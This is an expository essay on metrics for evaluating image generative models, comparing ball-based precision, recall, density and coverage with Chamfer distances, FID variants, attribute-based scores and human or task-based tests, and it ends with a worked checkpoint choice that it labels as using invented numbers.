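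One way to fix a misleading score is to limit how much each image can contribute to it. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with three generated points and k = 2. Two of the points each lie in three of the balls around real points and score 3/2, and the third is far from everything and scores 0. Density is (3/2 + 3/2 + 0)/3 = 1, a perfect result. If no point can score more than 1, the average falls to 2/3, which is the share of good points. They also shrink the largest balls to the median radius and rescale both measures so that a score of 0.8 means "as good as a set with 80% good samples". The rescaling worked when they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with obviously bad images. A real model's images may instead all be slightly wrong, so a score of 0.8 means that the model scores as well as such a set, not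 that 80% of its images are good.

### Two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls themselves are the problem. In their counterexample, five real points are at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The six generated points are the centre and the corners of another pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees and 12% larger. With k = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18, the length of the real pentagon's side. The centre lies inside all five balls, and each outer generated point lies inside two. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1, density is 15/6 = 2.5, and the Fréchet distance is 0, although no generated point coincides with a real one.

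The example proves that perfect scores don't imply matching sets. It is weaker evidence about evaluations with 50,000 images, because the balls shrink as the points become denser, at least in two dimensions. In a thousand dimensions they shrink very slowly, so the objection needs a test on real images.

Vashist and colleagues' Chamfer distances average the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour, instead of using balls. Fidelity uses the distances from generated to real embeddings, and coverage uses those from real to generated. Lower is better for both. A variant uses the K nearest neighbours instead of one. For the pentagons, the centre is 1 away from the nearest real point and each outer point is 0.66 away. Chamfer fidelity is therefore (1 + 5 × 0.66)/6 = 0.72, and Chamfer coverage is 0.66. Each image has its own distance, so a developer can list the least realistic outputs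 and the real photographs that the generator fails to reproduce.

### Distorted photographs

Vashist and colleagues tested the measures on 5,000 real images from LAION, a collection of images from the web. They encoded the images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added random noise to the latent codes, and decoded them, which visibly damaged the images. The originals served as the reference set. They repeated the test on ImageNet, with Inception in place of DINOv2.

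| | LAION, least noise | LAION, most noise | ImageNet, least noise | ImageNet, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Density | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chamfer fidelity | 31.38 | 34.96 | 8.79 | 10.57 |
| Chamfer coverage | 31.40 | 35.03 | 8.74 | 10.30 |

On LAION, only the Chamfer distances respond clearly. On ImageNet, Vashist and colleagues describe the ball-based measures as nearly unchanged, but one of them, density, fell by 18%, about as much as Chamfer fidelity rose (20%).

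The noise also raised both Chamfer distances, although it damaged individual pictures and did not reduce the variety of their subjects. Moving an embedding away from its neighbours lengthens the distance in both directions. A worse Chamfer coverage can therefore mean less variety or just worse pictures, and readers can tell which only when one distance changes without the other.

The test also differs from a real evaluation because every damaged picture has its original in the reference set. In another experiment with Inception, ImageNet and three neighbours, undamaged photographs without such a partner had a Chamfer fidelity of 11.21. The most damaged copies scored 10.57, which is better, even though the undamaged photographs had a larger reference set, which should only have shortened their distances. So the damage moves an embedding less than the usual distance between two different photographs.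 The size of the balls depends on that distance, which helps explain why the ball-based scores barely change, though the encoders are also partly at fault.

### Tests with nothing but real photographs

Using real photographs as the "generated" images keeps quality constant, so only coverage can vary. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of ImageNet with 10,000 other photographs. As the subsets grew from 10,000 to 50,000 photographs, recall went from 0.52 to 0.50, while Chamfer coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56 (lower is better). They count this as a failure of recall, since a denser set leaves fewer photographs without a close match. They suggest that the balls recall uses to decide whether a photograph is covered were already so large that extra images made no difference.

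But recall was far from its maximum, since about half of the reference photographs were still outside every ball. Recall stays flat because the balls around the candidate images shrink as those images get denser. Whether this is a fault depends on what coverage should mean. A measure of the distribution should give all the subsets the same value, because they all come from the same distribution. Räisä and colleagues therefore list sensitivity to dataset size as a defect. Chamfer coverage describes a finite set of images, which suits someone who will use exactly that set. When comparing generators, its dependence on sample size is a nuisance like FID's bias, and both generators need the same number of images.

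Other tests in the same paper make a stronger case. They changed the mix of 50,000 real photographs and kept everything else fixed.

| Set of real photographs | FID | Recall | Chamfer coverage | Chamfer fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.71 | 10.09 | 11.21 |
| 100 classes make up 90% of the set | 26.64 | 0.74 | 11.14 | 11.23 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.00 | 10.53 | 11.26 |
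| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.36 | 12.99 | 11.15 |

Chamfer coverage worsened in every altered set while Chamfer fidelity barely changed, as separate measures should behave. Recall improved slightly when 100 classes made up most of the set, but it dropped to exactly zero for the duplicates because a ball that reaches only to an identical copy has zero radius.

FID was far more sensitive to the proportions, though. When the 100 classes went from 10% of the set to 20%, FID rose from 0.76 to 1.32, while Chamfer coverage moved only from 10.09 to 10.10. One close match is enough for each real photograph, so coverage depends little on how often the generator produces that kind of picture.

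### What a short distance rewards

Chamfer fidelity measures distance to particular photographs, so a generator can lower it without making better pictures. One that copied the reference images would score zero. In Vashist and colleagues' benchmark, the 100,000 reference photographs come from the training set of 1.2 million. A generator that returned random training images would return a reference photograph about 8% of the time, and its other images would score like any real photograph. Using reference photographs from outside the training set would remove that advantage, but copied training images would still score as well as real photographs, so finding copies requires a separate search.

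A generator can also improve its Chamfer fidelity, where lower is better, by producing only typical pictures, since these have close neighbours among the reference photographs. This may already be happening. With 10,000 images, 10,000 reference photographs and Inception embeddings, the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50, while real photographs in the same set-up scored 10.59 in one test and 10.65 in another. Few people would conclude that iMF's pictures are more realistic than photographs. Researchers should therefore report the score for real images beside the generator's and treat a lower generator score as a warning.

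Vashist and colleagues did not compare Chamfer distance with human judgement. The closest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues' Precision Cross-Entropy, which averages the logarithm of the distance from each generated image to its k-th nearest real one. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it agreed with human error rates about as well as the Fréchet distance did. This suggests that nearest-neighbour distances are informative about realism, at least with DINOv2, but it doesn't show that they are better than FD-DINOv2.

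Fox and colleagues also found that coverage has two parts. They removed classes from a generator's output, 100 at a time, and coverage fell as it should. Then they raised the guidance scale of DiT-XL/2, which made the pictures within each class more alike, and coverage barely changed. Their own measure based on the distance from real images to generated ones barely changed either, so Chamfer coverage probably shares the weakness. To detect this loss they compare the spacing within each set:

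recall entropy = d × (average log spacing of generated images − average log spacing of real images)

Here d is the number of embedding coordinates, both sets have the same size, and the spacing is the distance to the k-th nearest image in the same set. A negative value means the generated images are tightly clustered. The value was highly sensitive to guidance.

### Several encoders

All these measures miss the faults that their encoder misses. Averaging over six encoders, as FDr^6 does, makes a score less dependent on any one of them but hides how they differ. A generator with ratios of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 13 has the same average, 3, as a generator with six ratios of 3, although the first has a severe fault that only one encoder detects and the second does moderately badly on all six. The result also depends on the type of average. The geometric mean, which is the sixth root of the ratios'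 product, is about 1.5 for the first generator and 3 for the second. Reporting all six ratios takes one line of a table and avoids having to choose an average.

An encoder that played no part in training or selection gives a more direct check. In Vashist and colleagues' benchmark, two one-step generators trained on the Inception distance, pMF-H and JiT-H, both have an FID of 0.39, but their FD-DINOv2 scores are 68 and 124, respectively. This training improved both distances for pMF-H, but it lowered JiT-H's FID from 1.65 while raising its FD-DINOv2 from 80. The two JiT-H versions also differ in sampling, since the released model used 99 network evaluations per image and the trained one uses one.

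An encoder is held out only if nobody has used it to make decisions. A team that picks its checkpoint by FD-DINOv2 needs a different encoder for the final report, preferably one trained on different data and for a different task. CLIP and SigLIP2 were both trained to match images with text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and MAE.

### Locating the difference

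Adding encoders shows whether a disagreement persists but not what it consists of. Lee and Kim's directional Fréchet distance can help identify that. In their comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, the direction with the second-largest share of FID corresponded loosely to brightness, weather and indoor versus outdoor scenes. Along that direction, the generated images matched the real ones on average but had only 56% of their variance. A developer could try to fix this loss of coverage, for instance by checking whether the model generates enough dark images.

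The names of the directions are less certain than the numbers. The match for that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.49. For the next direction, the similarity was 0.17 using the list of photographic concepts and 0.40 using a list of ImageNet classes. The matching ImageNet classes were foods, including crab, mashed potato and burritos. The fit can also substitute one concept for another that often occurs with it. A name is therefore best treated as a guess and checked by measuring the property itself, such as pixel brightness.

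Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, start with named attributes instead. They choose 20, such as "beard" or "makeup", use CLIP to estimate how strongly each image shows them, and compare the distributions of these strengths in the real and generated sets. A second score does the same for pairs of attributes. To test the method, they built three sets of celebrity photographs with equal numbers of men, women and people with glasses. In two sets only men wore glasses, and in the third only women did. The single-attribute score did not distinguish the sets (1.52 and 1.51). The score for the pair "men and eyeglasses" was 5.7 between the two matching sets and 251 when the comparison included the third.

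Stable Diffusion 1.5 reproduced attributes better than version 2.1 by this method, although version 2.1 has the better reported FID. The attribute estimates were right 81.7% of the time on labelled celebrity photographs, against 79.8% for the ordinary CLIP score, so some apparent differences will be CLIP errors. The method also cannot detect a fault that isn't on the list.

### Reference sets and error bars

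A difference from the reference set isn't necessarily a fault. In the test where 100 classes made up 90% of the set, every picture was a real photograph, and the FID of 26.64 came entirely from the proportions. That set might be ideal for someone who needs mostly those 100 classes, and its FID would be low against a reference set with the same mix. Evaluators should therefore choose a reference set that fits their purpose before they compute any scores. Changing the reference set afterwards could let them choose which model wins, since whether FID rises or falls can depend on the reference set.

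The error bars in Vashist and colleagues' benchmark come from resampling, so they leave out the larger variation between training runs. The only direct way to measure that variation is to train several networks per method, which hardly anyone can afford for the largest models. A team could instead repeat the comparison with smaller models, but this assumes, without proof, that the relative variation is similar at both sizes.

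### Asking people, or running the task

Räisä and colleagues point out that developers need only use a score that correlates with the quantity of interest when that quantity is impractical to measure. Otherwise, developers should measure the quantity itself.

When scores disagree, evaluators can test the images in their intended use. For images that people will look at, this means a blind comparison. An 80% chance of detecting a 60% to 40% preference at the usual 95% confidence level requires about 190 independent votes. A 55% to 45% preference requires about 780. Collecting that many votes is practical for a final choice between two checkpoints but not for comparing all 50 in a run. For synthetic training data, the test is to train a classifier or detector on the images.

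### The case for one number

Lee and Kim, who argue for examining the components of the Fréchet distance, still consider a single score useful because it makes models easy to compare and encourages competition. A single score also lets a program select automatically among hundreds of checkpoints. Separate scores for fidelity and coverage leave many pairs of models unranked, and someone then has to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

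A better argument, I think many practitioners would say, is discipline.

A developer with six scores can usually find one that favours the new model. If the new model were no better than the old one and the scores were independent, at least one would improve by chance 98% of the time (1 − 1/2⁶). Real scores are correlated, so the true figure is lower. Choosing a single score in advance removes the temptation to pick whichever one improved.

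These are good reasons to select by one number, but not to report only one. FID already weighs fidelity against coverage, using a built-in weighting that nobody chose. Extra scores also take little time to compute once the images exist. For 100,000 generated and 100,000 real embeddings, Vashist and colleagues needed 26 seconds for FID, 52 for precision and recall, and 4 for the Chamfer distances. A team can name its selection score before training, keep to it, and publish the others as a check.

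### A worked choice between three checkpoints

This table uses invented numbers for three checkpoints from one training run of an ImageNet generator, each scored once on 50,000 images at the same guidance scale. The Chamfer distances use CLIP, a different encoder from those used by FID and FD-DINOv2. "Spacing" is the typical distance between images of the same class, relative to real photographs.

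| Invented example | A: 400,000 steps | B: 600,000 steps | C: 800,000 steps | Unseen real photographs | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 8.10 | 8.05 | 8.62 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 262 | 240 | 221 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Chamfer fidelity | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.001 |
| Chamfer coverage | 0.455 | 0.454 | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.001 |
| Spacing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
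| Near-copies of training images | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – | – |

FID is lowest for B and FD-DINOv2 is lowest for C. The first step is to check whether the gaps between scores exceed measurement noise. The difference between two measurements of FID has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.04, so the gap of 0.05 between A and B could easily be chance. The gap of 0.57 between B and C is too large to be chance, as are all the gaps in FD-DINOv2. B matches A on FID, coverage and spacing, and beats it on FD-DINOv2 and fidelity, so A can be ruled out.

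The conflict between B and C is real. C's images are closer to real photographs than B's, but more real photographs lack a close match, and images within a class are more alike. Worse image quality can't explain the poorer coverage, because fidelity improved. Copying doesn't explain the better fidelity, because near-copies are equally rare in both and C's fidelity value hasn't fallen below the value for real photographs. The most likely explanation is that C gained realism but lost variety within classes, and that FID penalises this loss more heavily than FD-DINOv2 does.

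The guidance scale also trades fidelity against variety, so the team should next try C with weaker guidance. If this restores some variety but C loses its lead in fidelity, and no setting makes either checkpoint better at both, the scores can't settle the choice. It then depends on what the model will be used for.

Suppose the team wants images for training a classifier. For each checkpoint, it trains five classifiers on the same number of generated pictures and tests them on real photographs. The average accuracy is 71.9% with B's pictures and 70.2% with C's. If the standard deviation between classifiers trained on the same checkpoint's pictures is 0.4 points, the difference of 1.7 points has a standard error of about 0.25, so the team should choose B. For an app that shows users one picture at a time, the team would run a blind comparison instead. If C won 570 of 1,000 independent votes,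 its share would be more than four standard errors above an even split, and the team should choose C despite its worse FID.

Either result applies only to these saved networks. To claim that 600,000 steps is the best training length for this kind of generator, the team would have to retrain it from several seeds and see whether the same trade-off appears.
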